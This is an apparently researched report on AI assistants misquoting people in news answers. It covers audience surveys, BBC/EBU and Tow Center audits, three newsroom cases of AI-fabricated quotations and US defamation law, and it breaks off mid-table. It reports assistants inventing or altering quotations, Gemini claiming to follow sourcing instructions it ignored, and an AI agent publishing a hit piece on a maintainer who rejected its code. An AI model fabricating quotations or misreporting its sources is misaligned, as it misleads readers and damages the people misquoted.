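The small gaps between these figures are weak evidence of which errors do most harm. People were predicting their own reactions, and nearly everyone disapproves of errors when asked. The predictions also apply only if the reader notices the error. When Ipsos measured instinctive responses, only 38% agreed that they would question information in an AI summary, although 64% agreed that it was important to watch for errors. One man in the workshops said that most people skim and miss small mistakes. Readers who don't notice a misquotation trust the assistant as much as before and are left with a false belief.

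The survey included an experiment that tested warnings rather than quotations. Ipsos showed half the sample an AI news summary and the other half a summary with additional explanatory text. Once people knew that summaries may contain mistakes, the share who instinctively rejected the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" rose by 11 percentage points, and 45% said they would be less likely to ask AI about the news in future. This effect may not last, because some workshop participants went back to skimming when a later summary looked clean and cited familiar names.

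Errors by an AI assistant can also damage the reputation of the news organisation it cites. In the BBC's research, 42% of respondents said errors in an AI summary would lower their trust in the original news source. When Ipsos asked who was to blame for an error, respondents assigned 13% of the blame to news providers, 20% to the technology and 18% to the companies behind it. People can trust an outlet less without holding it mainly responsible for the error.

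Workshop participants tended to blame the AI tool for technical errors such as a wrong date, but they were more suspicious of the named source when an error changed the meaning. This is a problem for outlets whose accurate reports are misquoted by an assistant. A user who heard that ChatGPT had credited Svyrydenko's words to Zelensky, and never opened the cited article, might well blame its publisher.

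### Trust and checking

The use of AI to get information has grown quickly. The Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford University, commissioned a survey of about 2,000 people in each of nine countries in August and September 2026 for Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*. Felix Simon summarises the main results in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026). In the previous week, 38% of respondents had used AI to get information, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. In the six countries with earlier data, 9% used it for news.

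Among people who had used AI for news, 72% trusted the answers. Yet only 21% of respondents said they used AI because it gave them more reliable information than other sources, while 64% cited speed and ease. People who use AI for convenience have little reason to spend time finding the original speech to check a quotation.

Trust looks lower in *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, which covers far more countries. In that survey, 20% of the public trusted news from chatbots, with rates of 44% among chatbot users and 17% among everyone else. The two surveys cover different populations, so the gap between 72% and 44% doesn't show a change over time.

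A correct statistic can mislead when its context is missing, just as a truncated quotation can. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But most of those respondents never use chatbots for news. Among people who do, the share is 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives the 4% straight after a figure for active users without saying that it includes non-users, so readers could easily conclude that almost no chatbot user ever checks a source.

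Even the 42% figure is self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that respondents may misremember or give the answer that makes them look good. Other surveys asked different questions and got lower figures. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, about a third of people who saw AI answers in search said they consistently clicked the source links, and 28% said they rarely or never did. In the UK, Ipsos found that 26% of ChatGPT users would click at least one media link in an answer (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Ipsos did the study for AOP, a publishers' body with an interest in showing that AI takes readers away from its members.

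The Reuters Institute found that people who click through from chatbots are more likely than those who come from search or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. The Decoder gives the shares as 44% and 43%. A reader who clicked through to verify the news might have caught the misattributed Svyrydenko quotation.

A familiar name beside the link may discourage that effort. In the same AOP survey of 1,000 people, trust in an AI answer was above 90% when respondents completely trusted the outlet it cited, about 25% when they were neutral and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) treats the outlet's reputation as the cause. The correlation can't establish that, since some people may be more trusting of everything. If an outlet's reputation does carry over to the answer,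 a misquotation will be most convincing when the assistant cites a newspaper the reader trusts, even if that newspaper quoted the speaker correctly.

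## Audits of AI assistants answering news questions

The best figures for how often AI assistants misquote people come from two studies by public broadcasters, which tested answers from December 2024 and from May and June 2025. In the larger study, about one in eight answers with a direct quotation had a serious error in quoting. No audit from 2026 appears to have measured this rate again.

### The BBC's first study

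In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and asked them to use BBC articles where possible. It opened its website to the assistants for the test, and BBC journalists who knew the topics judged 362 answers on seven criteria. These included accuracy, attribution and impartiality, according to *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (Price, 2025).

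The journalists found a significant problem in 51% of the answers, and 13% of the quotations sourced to BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the cited article (reported in Owen, 2025).

That percentage comes from only eight quotations. According to Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, the BBC found eight altered or missing quotations, and 62 answers quoted the BBC. Eight divided by 62 is 13%, but this divides quotations by answers. If a typical answer quoted the BBC more than once, the share of bad quotations was lower than 13%. If several of the eight appeared in one answer, the share of bad answers was lower too. Even if eight of the 62 answers contained a bad quotation, that would fit an underlying rate anywhere from about 7% to 23%. ChatGPT was the only assistant with no such errors, which could easily be luck with numbers this small.

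Perplexity's errors included misquoting a statement that the singer Liam Payne's family made after his death and misrepresenting what the widow of the broadcaster Michael Mosley had said. Family statements are usually short and written, so they should be among the easiest to quote accurately.

Perplexity also attributed opinions to the BBC that the BBC had not expressed. Its answer described Iran's actions in the Middle East as "restrained" and Israel's response as "aggressive", but Price notes that the cited BBC article contained no such description.

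### The study by 22 broadcasters

For the October 2025 study, the BBC and the EBU recruited broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They chose 30 core questions from what audiences had searched for, such as "What did Marine Le Pen do?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants the questions in its own language, starting a new chat for each one. It also added an instruction to use its own reporting, such as "Use NPR sources where possible."

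The free versions ran on their default settings, which meant GPT-4o for ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini. Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model, and the EBU doesn't identify which models they used. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions, plus a few hundred to questions that individual broadcasters had added. The organisers hid the assistants' names from the journalists.

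For direct quotations, the journalists checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. They could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". A problem was significant if it had a material effect, so changing a word without changing the meaning should have counted only as "some issues". This standard is looser than the toolkit's, which counts any change of wording as an error.

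| Assistant | Answers with a direct quotation | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 43 (23%) | 134 (71%) | 5 (3%) |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 80 (26%) | 192 (62%) | 6 (2%) |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 65 (25%) | 158 (60%) | 11 (4%) |
| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 103 (36%) | 99 (34%) | 29 (10%) |
| All four | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 291 (28%) | 583 (55%) | 51 (5%) |

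The EBU highlights the 12% figure. Under the toolkit's stricter rule, the relevant figure is probably closer to 40%, the share of answers containing quotes that had any quotation problem. Only about a third of Gemini's answers containing quotes had no such problem.

Copilot did best partly because it quoted less. It used direct quotations in 28% of its answers, against 46% for Perplexity, and fewer, shorter quotations leave fewer chances for error. But Copilot had the worst record on context, with significant problems in 23% of its answers, compared with around 10% for each of the other three. Journalists at the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to Copilot having the shortest answers. Making an assistant quote less could therefore reduce misquotation but still leave readers misinformed about what a politician meant.

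The EBU didn't publish how many of the 128 answers contained invented quotations, how many contained altered ones, and how many gave real words to the wrong speaker.

### Why the two figures don't show a trend

The difference between 13% and 12% doesn't show that assistants improved, because the first figure is a share of quotations, while the October figure is the share of answers with at least one serious quotation error. If an assistant gives ten answers with four quotations each and gets two quotations wrong, in different answers, 5% of its quotations are wrong but 20% of its answers contain a misquotation.

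The studies also counted different errors. The BBC counted quotations that were missing or changed in any way, while the October study's 12% leaves out minor problems. But the October study also counted correct words credited to the wrong speaker, and it covered quotations from any source, not just one broadcaster's articles. Comparing the BBC's 13% with the 40% for all quotation problems would wrongly suggest that misquotation had tripled in six months.

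A fairer comparison uses only the BBC's answers, 362 from the first round and 237 from the second. The share with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Significant problems with context fell from 22% to 13%, and failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Both of these falls are probably too large to be due to chance, but the drop in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be.

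These results suggest that the assistants got better at keeping the surrounding facts and making clear whose view is whose, both of which matter when reporting what people say. The improvement in context was very uneven, though. Gemini's rate of context problems fell from 36% to 5%, while Copilot's stayed at about 24% and Perplexity's at about 14%.

The BBC also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round to free ones in the second, which should have made improvement harder. But the organisers had to set the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which assistants are known to struggle with. The EBU gives no BBC-only figure for quotations, so the two rounds can't be compared to see whether misquotation was becoming rarer.

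### A joke quoted as evidence

On 4 June 2025, Gemini gave Radio France an answer about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute that both altered a quotation and lost its context. Gemini replied that, according to Radio France, Musk had allegedly made the salute, and it supported this by quoting the satirical segment "Charline Explodes the Facts". It linked to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the material.

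Gemini offered the quotation "Très explicite, ce n'est pas un coucou nazi, non, non" as evidence that Musk made the salute. Radio France's own transcript reads "Très explicite, c'était pas un « coucou nazi »". Gemini moved the sentence into the present tense, removed the inner quotation marks and added "non, non". "Coucou" is a casual way of saying hello, so the original joke seems to be that the gesture was much more than a friendly wave. Without the inner marks, and with "non, non" at the end, the line reads like an earnest denial that Musk made the salute.

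The evaluator wrote that the answer had "zero context, nothing" and worried that Gemini was spreading false information in Radio France's name. An answer like this can count against an assistant under quotation, context, sourcing and opinion at once, so the study's percentages for those criteria overlap. Adding them would overstate the number of bad answers.

Perplexity made a similar mistake without using quotation marks. When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity drew on a satirical column and reported that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can now provoke hostility. It didn't identify this as a columnist's joke, and a check of quotations would have missed the error.

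### Tracing a passage to its source

The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, ran the reverse test, giving chatbots the exact words and asking where they came from.

The Tow Center's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) tested whether ChatGPT could identify the sources of 200 passages from articles by 20 publishers, checking the publisher, date and link it gave for each. ChatGPT got at least one of these details wrong 153 times, and acknowledged that it couldn't answer accurately only seven times. Forty of the passages came from publishers that had blocked its search crawler, so blocking can explain at most 40 of the failures.

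In one case, ChatGPT attributed a reader's letter in the Orlando Sentinel to a Time article published ten days before the letter. In another, it attributed a New York Times article on whales to a website that had plagiarised the whole piece. ChatGPT's answers also varied between attempts. It first attributed a Washington Post passage to The New York Times with the wrong date, then got everything right when the researchers asked again.

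The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from March 2025, extended the test to eight tools and 1,600 queries. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and signalled doubt in only 15 answers. The researchers asked for the publication date but graded only the article, publisher and link. The earlier test did grade dates, but its published totals combine them with other details, so neither test shows how often chatbots misdate a passage.

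Both tests measure whether a chatbot can identify where and when a passage was published. They don't measure how accurately it quotes, because the researchers supplied the wording. A chatbot could identify every article and still misquote the people in it. The passages were also excerpts from articles and not necessarily anyone's speech, so a correct answer shows who published the words but not who said them.

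OpenAI called the 2024 study "an atypical test of our product" and complained that the Tow Center had withheld its data before publication. The first criticism is fair if the aim is to estimate errors in ordinary use, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask for its link, but someone who doubts a politician's quotation might do so. The Tow Center chose passages whose source appeared in Google's first three results, so a reader checking a quotation at the time would have done much better with a Google search.

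Gemini sometimes refused to identify passages that seemed to be about politics and suggested Google Search instead. The Tow Center presents this as a failing because the publishers had allowed Gemini's crawler. For a quotation from a public figure, though, refusing was more useful than giving a confident wrong answer.

### What the 2026 audits measure

By the time the October 2025 study came out, OpenAI had moved free ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to a basic version of GPT-5, and Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a press release that month, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Newer audits by other groups have tested later models, but on different tasks.

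*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative audit. Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. The researchers compare these results with a similar earlier test, on which the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024.

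Some of the questions asked for exact quotations, but Suzgun and colleagues didn't score those separately. Their method also couldn't measure misquotation well. Picking the right wording from five options is much easier than producing it, and average accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when they removed the options for one day's questions. Even then, the graders accepted any answer with the same meaning, so a paraphrase would pass, and presumably so would an altered quotation that kept the gist.

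Their analysis of 1,497 errors is still useful. More than 70% arose because the chatbot found no suitable source, or found one that covered the same topic with different details. In some cases, a chatbot without the right article answered from general knowledge of the subject instead of finding what a particular speaker had claimed. Chatbots that found the right article seldom misread it, and misreadings made up only 3.3% of the errors. If the same holds for quotations, developers could prevent many misquotations by improving search. However, in 2025 ChatGPT and Perplexity got Svyrydenko's and Graham's words wrong even though the articles they cited had them right.

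Chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored only 19% to 70% when Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail, and the chatbot most prone to this error accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Users can introduce the same kind of error when they half remember a speech and ask why the wrong minister said something.

Every chatbot also did worst in Hindi, with an average of 79% against 89% to 91% for the other languages. The chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English sources that reported different details. An Indian politician's Hindi words could be translated into English for a news report and then back into Hindi for the chatbot's answer, the kind of double translation that Reuters warns its reporters about.

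Other audits are less directly about quotation. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested whether four models credit Canadian journalism. With web search on, the models linked to a Canadian news site in 52% of answers but named a Canadian source in the text of only 28%. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots in August about false claims and fake content circulating online, and found that multiple models repeated misinformation. A chatbot could do well on that test and still misquote the fact-checker who debunked a claim.

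AI assistants have probably become better at quoting people since 2025, as they have at other tasks. But getting facts right is weak evidence that they quote people word for word, and the size of any improvement is unknown.

### How far to trust the broadcasters' figures

The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they were judging how AI companies treated journalism from their own newsrooms. The EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism, and high error rates help their case. Hiding the assistants' names guarded against favoritism between Copilot and Gemini, but not against any bias the journalists had about AI in general.

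This matters less for quotations than for the other criteria, because anyone can compare a quotation with the article. The figure may even be too low, because journalists judging the answers could check their own broadcaster's archive quickly but may have missed errors in quotations from elsewhere. Of the 128 answers with a serious quotation error, 87 had at least one in a quotation attributed to the judge's own broadcaster. The journalists' feedback to the EBU suggested that fully checking one answer could take several hours.

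Disagreement between raters is a more serious problem. The EBU briefed the journalists, gave them worked examples and had project teams review every significant issue, but it published no measure of how often two raters would agree on the same answer. The share of answers with any significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. With around 120 answers per broadcaster, that gap is too wide to be due to chance alone, and the EBU accepts that differences in how people applied the scale probably contributed.

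For quotations, the range was 2% to 25%, but this spread may be largely due to chance. Broadcasters averaged only about 46 answers containing a quotation. If the true rate were 12% for all of them, chance alone would spread their results from roughly 3% to 21%. These figures therefore can't show that assistants misquote more in one language than in another.

Sorting errors into types is harder than spotting them. In tests by Suzgun and colleagues, three AI models grading answers as right or wrong were unanimous on 95% of them, but three models classifying errors by type were unanimous only 55% of the time. Journalists may do better, but the error categories in the October study also overlap. For example, the EBU lists ChatGPT's misattribution to Zelensky both as a quotation error and as a failure to credit an opinion properly.

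The figure for Gemini may partly reflect missing links to sources as well as misquotation. The journalists had to compare each quotation with its cited source, but 42% of Gemini's answers gave no direct link to any source. They might have rated an accurate quotation "significant issues" or "don't know" because they couldn't trace it. That could explain why Gemini had by far the most "don't know" ratings, and it makes the gap between Gemini and the others less certain than the figures of 20% and 11% suggest.

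The instruction to use a named broadcaster probably affected Gemini too. In 54% of its answers, it made claims such as "according to RTVE and other sources" that were wrong or impossible to verify, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. The EBU suspects that Gemini was claiming to follow the instruction without doing so. Direct requests also made models name their sources more often in Bridgman and Owen's study, where the rates rose to between 74% and 97%. People who ask a question without such instructions may therefore see fewer false credits to broadcasters, but also fewer credits of any kind.

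In another respect the tests were easier than everyday use, because many of the broadcasters lifted their usual blocks on AI crawlers for the study. An assistant that can't open the original article has to take a quotation from someone else's account of it, where the wording may already have changed.

Testing free versions made sense because most people use them, but it doesn't show whether subscribers get better quotations. The Tow Center found that the paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more passages correctly than the free ones but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined to answer less often. A paid assistant that declines less often might also both quote and misquote people more.

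None of the example questions that the EBU published is about what somebody said. The assistants didn't need to include quotations in answers about tariffs or the war in Ukraine, and could have left out doubtful ones. But an assistant can't answer a request for a minister's exact words on a particular day without quoting the minister, and neither study measured how often such answers would be right.

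## Newsroom errors caused by AI-generated quotations

Journalists ask AI tools for a politician's recent words, and some have printed the answers without checking them. In three cases from early 2026, the journalists responsible were a bureau chief, a senior reporter who covered AI and a former editor-in-chief. They or their employers have explained enough to reconstruct most of what happened.

### A summary printed as Poilievre's words

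On 14 April 2026, The New York Times published a false quotation from Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader. It appeared in an article reporting that the prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority in Parliament, helped by members of other parties who had joined his Liberals. The article said that Poilievre, in a March speech, had called these defectors "turncoats" who, if they had any integrity, should "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". Press Gazette's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of newsroom mistakes, includes the full quotation, which also demands that the people decide whether they want a Liberal.

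The Times gave its fullest explanation to Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. A spokesperson said that the reporter, Canada bureau chief Matina Stevis-Gridneff, had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what it presented as quotes transcribed from it. The remark the Times printed was the tool's own summary of his comments. The spokesperson wouldn't name the tool, and Stevis-Gridneff said she was not at liberty to discuss the incident.

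A reader called Iris was the first to notice the error. Iris had looked through Poilievre's March speeches without finding the quotation, and on 15 April replied to Stevis-Gridneff's Bluesky post about the article to ask where the quotation came from. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, and the spokesperson said the delay was because Stevis-Gridneff didn't use Bluesky regularly.

The corrected article quotes an April speech in which Poilievre gives his "personal opinion" that when members of Parliament switch parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". The false quotation also appeals to the voters, but in it he demands that the defectors resign at once, whereas in the speech he proposes a new power for constituents to remove them by petition.

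Poilievre was also more cautious about policy than the false quotation suggests. At a press conference on 9 April, he stopped short of promising to try to ban floor crossing, according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CJME, and in 2012 he had voted against a bill that would have banned it. He told the Canadian Taxpayers Federation that he had long supported letting voters recall their MPs, and ended with "let's take a look at it", according to the federation's *Poilievre right to support recall legislation in Ottawa*.

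The tool's wording matched his anger fairly well. AM800 CKLW's *Poilievre deflects question on leadership after another Conservative MP defects to Liberals* (2026) reports that at the same press conference he accused the latest defector, Marilyn Gladu, of "going back on her word". rdnewsNOW reported that after the by-elections that completed Carney's majority, Poilievre posted on X about politicians "who betrayed the people who voted for them", which is as harsh as "turncoats".

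Misdating the remark to March also matters because it puts the remark before Gladu's defection on 8 April, which had brought the Liberals within reach of a majority.

This case is close to the border between an altered and a fabricated quotation. The tool apparently had a real speech to summarise, but nobody has identified a sentence in the speech that the printed quotation distorts. In the editors' note, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, the Times says that Poilievre didn't call the defectors turncoats in the April speech. The quotation is therefore best classed as fabricated and wrongly dated, even though parts of it resemble his views.

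### Invented sentences from Shambaugh's blog

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected code from what appeared to be an AI agent, a program that acts online with little supervision. The agent's account then published an attack on him, which he described at length in a blog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026). He isn't a public figure in the usual sense, but his case is unusually easy to check because that public post is the only source text.

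The technology site Ars Technica covered the story on 13 February and attributed several quotations to Shambaugh's blog. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, later took full responsibility for them. In the statement excerpted in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, Edwards says he was adding material from Shambaugh's post to an existing draft. He tried to extract relevant passages word for word with an experimental tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code. The tool refused to process the post, which described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.

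He said he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of Shambaugh's words during that exchange, according to Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. He was working from bed with a fever and had hardly slept. Neither outlet reports him explaining how the paraphrase got into quotation marks.

Shambaugh, who discovered the false quotations, had a different theory. His blog blocks AI tools from reading it, so he guessed in a follow-up post that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations.

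The wording fits Edwards's account better. Creative Collaboration's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* (2026), a partial copy of the withdrawn article, quotes Shambaugh as writing that "open source maintainers function as supply chain gatekeepers for widely used software". In his real post, Shambaugh calls matplotlib some of the most "widely used software" in the world. He also describes himself as the target of an operation against "a supply chain gatekeeper", in a passage Willison quoted the day before the Ars Technica article appeared. ChatGPT could have taken these phrases from elsewhere, but they are what one would expect from a model condensing the post.

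The invented quotations kept Shambaugh's concern about attacks on people's reputations but not his style. He wrote that an AI had "attempted to bully its way into your software", while the invented quotations sound like a policy paper, with remarks such as "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* confirmed that this remark doesn't appear in his blog.

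Most of these quotations are fabricated, though the one about gatekeepers could be classed as altered. The article also based some of its analysis on them. After quoting Shambaugh on how false content can join a "persistent public record", it said this observation had implications well beyond open source and went on to discuss employers who search for people's names. Deleting the quotation would have left several sentences of analysis of a remark that nobody had made.

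### Vandermeersch's newsletter

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC for nine years and later ran the Irish division of the publisher Mediahuis. In October 2025 he began writing a newsletter as the company's fellow in "Journalism and Society". An NRC investigation found false quotations in 15 of his 53 pieces, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). Desmarais (2026) reports in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* that there were dozens of false quotations, and that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never made the statements.

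In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch writes that he summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook and worked from the summaries. He says he "wrongly put words into people's mouths" when he should have presented the material as paraphrase. Some of the quotations reflected his own interpretation of what people had said.

One of the people Vandermeersch misquoted rejects this explanation in *Did I Really Say That?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). Vandermeersch had written about a CJR issue on the future of journalism and quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists. Menno van den Bos, the reporter who investigated the newsletter, couldn't find the quotations in that issue or anywhere else. The person contesting the explanation, one of the eight, also searched in vain for any occasion when they might have spoken about "immersive knowledge", and argues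 that a quotation can't be a paraphrase if there were no original words.

That objection seems right for these eight, which are fabricated quotations with false sources. Paraphrase could still explain some of the others, since Vandermeersch was also summarising reports whose authors had views on the subject, but his account doesn't distinguish paraphrases from fabrications.

### How a summary becomes a quotation

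A small edit can make a summary look like speech. The Canadian Press reported Poilievre's opinion that constituents should be able to force a by-election by petition if their MP defects. Deleting the mention of his opinion and putting the rest in quotation marks would turn this into a sentence he may never have spoken. The result would still express his view because the report was careful, but the same edit to a loose summary would attribute the summariser's mistakes to the speaker.

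Summaries also tend to leave out the hesitations and qualifications that make real speech awkward to quote. Poilievre's actual sentence starts with "My personal opinion is" and reaches its point slowly. The false one is shorter and angrier, with a neat contrast between tonight and tomorrow. Vandermeersch writes that language models produce "irresistible quotes", and admits that he had repeatedly warned colleagues about this.

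In the Times case, the tool presented its summary as a transcript. Vandermeersch seems to have added at least some of the quotation marks himself, although his remark about irresistible quotes suggests that the tools supplied others ready-made. A false transcript is more dangerous than a summary because the tool appears to have done the transcribing already, whereas a reporter who adds the quotation marks has a chance to remember that the text is a summary.

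All three journalists skipped a check that was available to them. Stevis-Gridneff had a link to the video, and Vandermeersch could have opened the publications he cited. Edwards could have searched Shambaugh's post for each sentence, a comparison that software can also make. An AI tool that finds the right video is still useful, provided the reporter then quotes from the video. The Irish Times columnist Fintan O'Toole therefore went too far when, according to CJR, he concluded from Vandermeersch's case that there is no effective "responsible use of AI" in this type of journalism.

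### How the publishers corrected the errors

| Case | Who raised it | What happened to the text | What readers were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poilievre | A reader, the day after publication | The Times substituted a real quotation 17 days after publication | A note at the end said that AI had rendered a summary as a quotation |
| Shambaugh | Shambaugh himself | Ars Technica removed the whole article on the day it appeared | An editor's note two days later admitted fabricated quotations and apologised |
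| Vandermeersch | NRC, although he already knew of some errors | He had left the known errors uncorrected for months | He published an admission on his newsletter |

The Times's method was the most useful to readers, because the article now contains what Poilievre said. But the correction came late, and Cyca points out that most people who would ever see the article had probably read it by then. The false version had also run in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

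Ars Technica acted much faster but explained less. In the site's *Editor's Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher wrote that direct quotations "must always reflect what a source actually said". He added that a review of recent work had found no other problems. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the full text and state exactly why it had retracted the article, because some people had already taken the retraction to mean that his story about the agent was wrong. Readers commenting on Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* also objected that anyone who had missed the original couldn't tell what the problem was.

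After the article was removed, the quotations remained online in Creative Collaboration's copy, which still attributes them to Shambaugh and carries no correction. A better correction would have kept the article online, marked the false quotations and put his actual words beside them.

Vandermeersch's handling was the worst of the three. Desmarais reports that Vandermeersch learned in 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations, and Vandermeersch concedes that he should have corrected them immediately. Mediahuis suspended him, as The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI* reported. Briefly's *Mediahuis suspends Peter Vandermeersch after former Irish boss admits misuse of AI* adds that the company removed several articles from the Irish Independent's website. This detail needs confirming because Briefly's article is an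 automated summary of a news report.

The consequences for the journalists varied. Ars Technica dismissed Edwards and promised readers a guide to its use of AI, according to Harrison Dupré. The Times announced no penalty for Stevis-Gridneff. Cyca contrasts this with the paper's treatment of Alex Preston, a freelance reviewer it dropped after an AI tool inserted passages from a Guardian review into his copy. Cyca argues that newspapers find it easier to punish freelancers than senior staff.

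### Cases that nobody notices

Press Gazette's tracker contains few other cases of this kind. The April version, *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), mostly lists invented authors, fake experts and articles written by AI. The closest match is an article that the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland withdrew in 2025 after its editor concluded that the quotations were probably fabricated. The people quoted weren't politicians, and the editor didn't establish that AI had written the quotations.

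Other reports describe two cases involving public figures, though neither shows AI misquoting one. The sentence that McClatchy's reviewers missed confused the accusers of the politician Eric Swalwell in a Sacramento Bee story about allegations against him, an error closer to misattribution than to a false quotation. CJR reports that the paper removed the sentence without publishing a correction. In Britain, according to CJR's article on Vandermeersch, a book by the commentator Matt Goodwin appeared to contain quotations that didn't exist, and some of its citations had traces of ChatGPT in their web addresses.

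The small number of known cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Tobitt's April list included neither Ars Technica nor Vandermeersch, although both stories were already public. Errors also go unlisted if nobody notices them. Some came to light because Iris happened to search a month of speeches and Shambaugh happened to read an article about himself. A politician quoted by hundreds of outlets every day is less likely to spot one false sentence, especially if it roughly matches their views.

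Invented quotations are probably also more likely to be caught, because altered ones are harder to find with a search. In the broadcasters' audit, minor quotation problems were more than twice as common as serious ones, but none of these newsroom cases came to light because of a small change.

The figure of 15 out of 53 describes one enthusiastic writer, so it is not an error rate for journalists who use AI. It counts pieces with at least one false quotation, not the share of quotations that were false. It may also be too low, since NRC could count only the cases it found.

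## The law on altered and truncated quotations

A misquoted public figure can sue for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. American courts don't treat every altered quotation as false, and a publisher may owe no damages even for one that reverses a politician's meaning if the reporter honestly believed it was accurate. German courts are much stricter about words presented as a quotation. The cases below all concern human publishers, since suits against AI companies are newer and raise separate questions.

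### What a plaintiff has to prove

In *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc* (2025), Judge Grant sets out the five elements of a public figure's defamation claim under Florida law: the defendant published the statement to someone other than the plaintiff, the statement was false, the defendant was sufficiently at fault, the plaintiff suffered actual damage, and the statement was defamatory. California's libel statute describes defamatory content as anything that exposes a person to hatred, contempt or ridicule, leads others to shun them, or tends to injure them in their work.

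A misquotation can fail any one of these requirements. For example, a newspaper that reported only Trudeau's "you're a very smart guy" would give a false impression of his speech, but few people would think less of a prime minister for complimenting a president.

Public figures who lose defamation suits usually do so because they cannot prove the required level of fault. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required public officials to prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. Three years later the Court extended the rule to other public figures. To show recklessness, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence that the publisher had serious doubts about the statement or knew it was probably false. Carelessness is not enough, so a reporter's decision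 to trust an AI tool's summary without opening the video it links to probably isn't actual malice on its own.

Courts also forgive minor inaccuracies if "the substance, the gist, the sting" of a statement is true. This rule is harder to apply to quotations than to other statements, because calling a quotation true can mean that the person said it or that what it asserts is true.

### Six passages about a psychoanalyst

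The leading American case on altered quotations is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1991. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, was projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives until its board dismissed him after he turned against Freudian theory. Janet Malcolm interviewed him and wrote a long article that The New Yorker published in 1983 and Knopf later reissued as a book. Much of the article consists of long passages in quotation marks, and one reviewer concluded that Masson's "own words" revealed a grandiose egotist. When Masson complained, Malcolm replied that he had said everything "almost word for word".

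Masson sued for libel. The tapes, which ran to more than 40 hours, confirmed some of the quotations he had challenged, and those dropped out of the case. None of the six that remained matched the tapes. Malcolm said she hadn't recorded every conversation and had typed up notes of the others, then thrown away the handwritten originals. Masson denied that she had taken any notes.

The Court was deciding only whether a jury should hear the case, so it had to assume that Masson was telling the truth except where the tapes showed otherwise.

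| What Malcolm printed | What the tapes contain | The Court's view |
|---|---|---|
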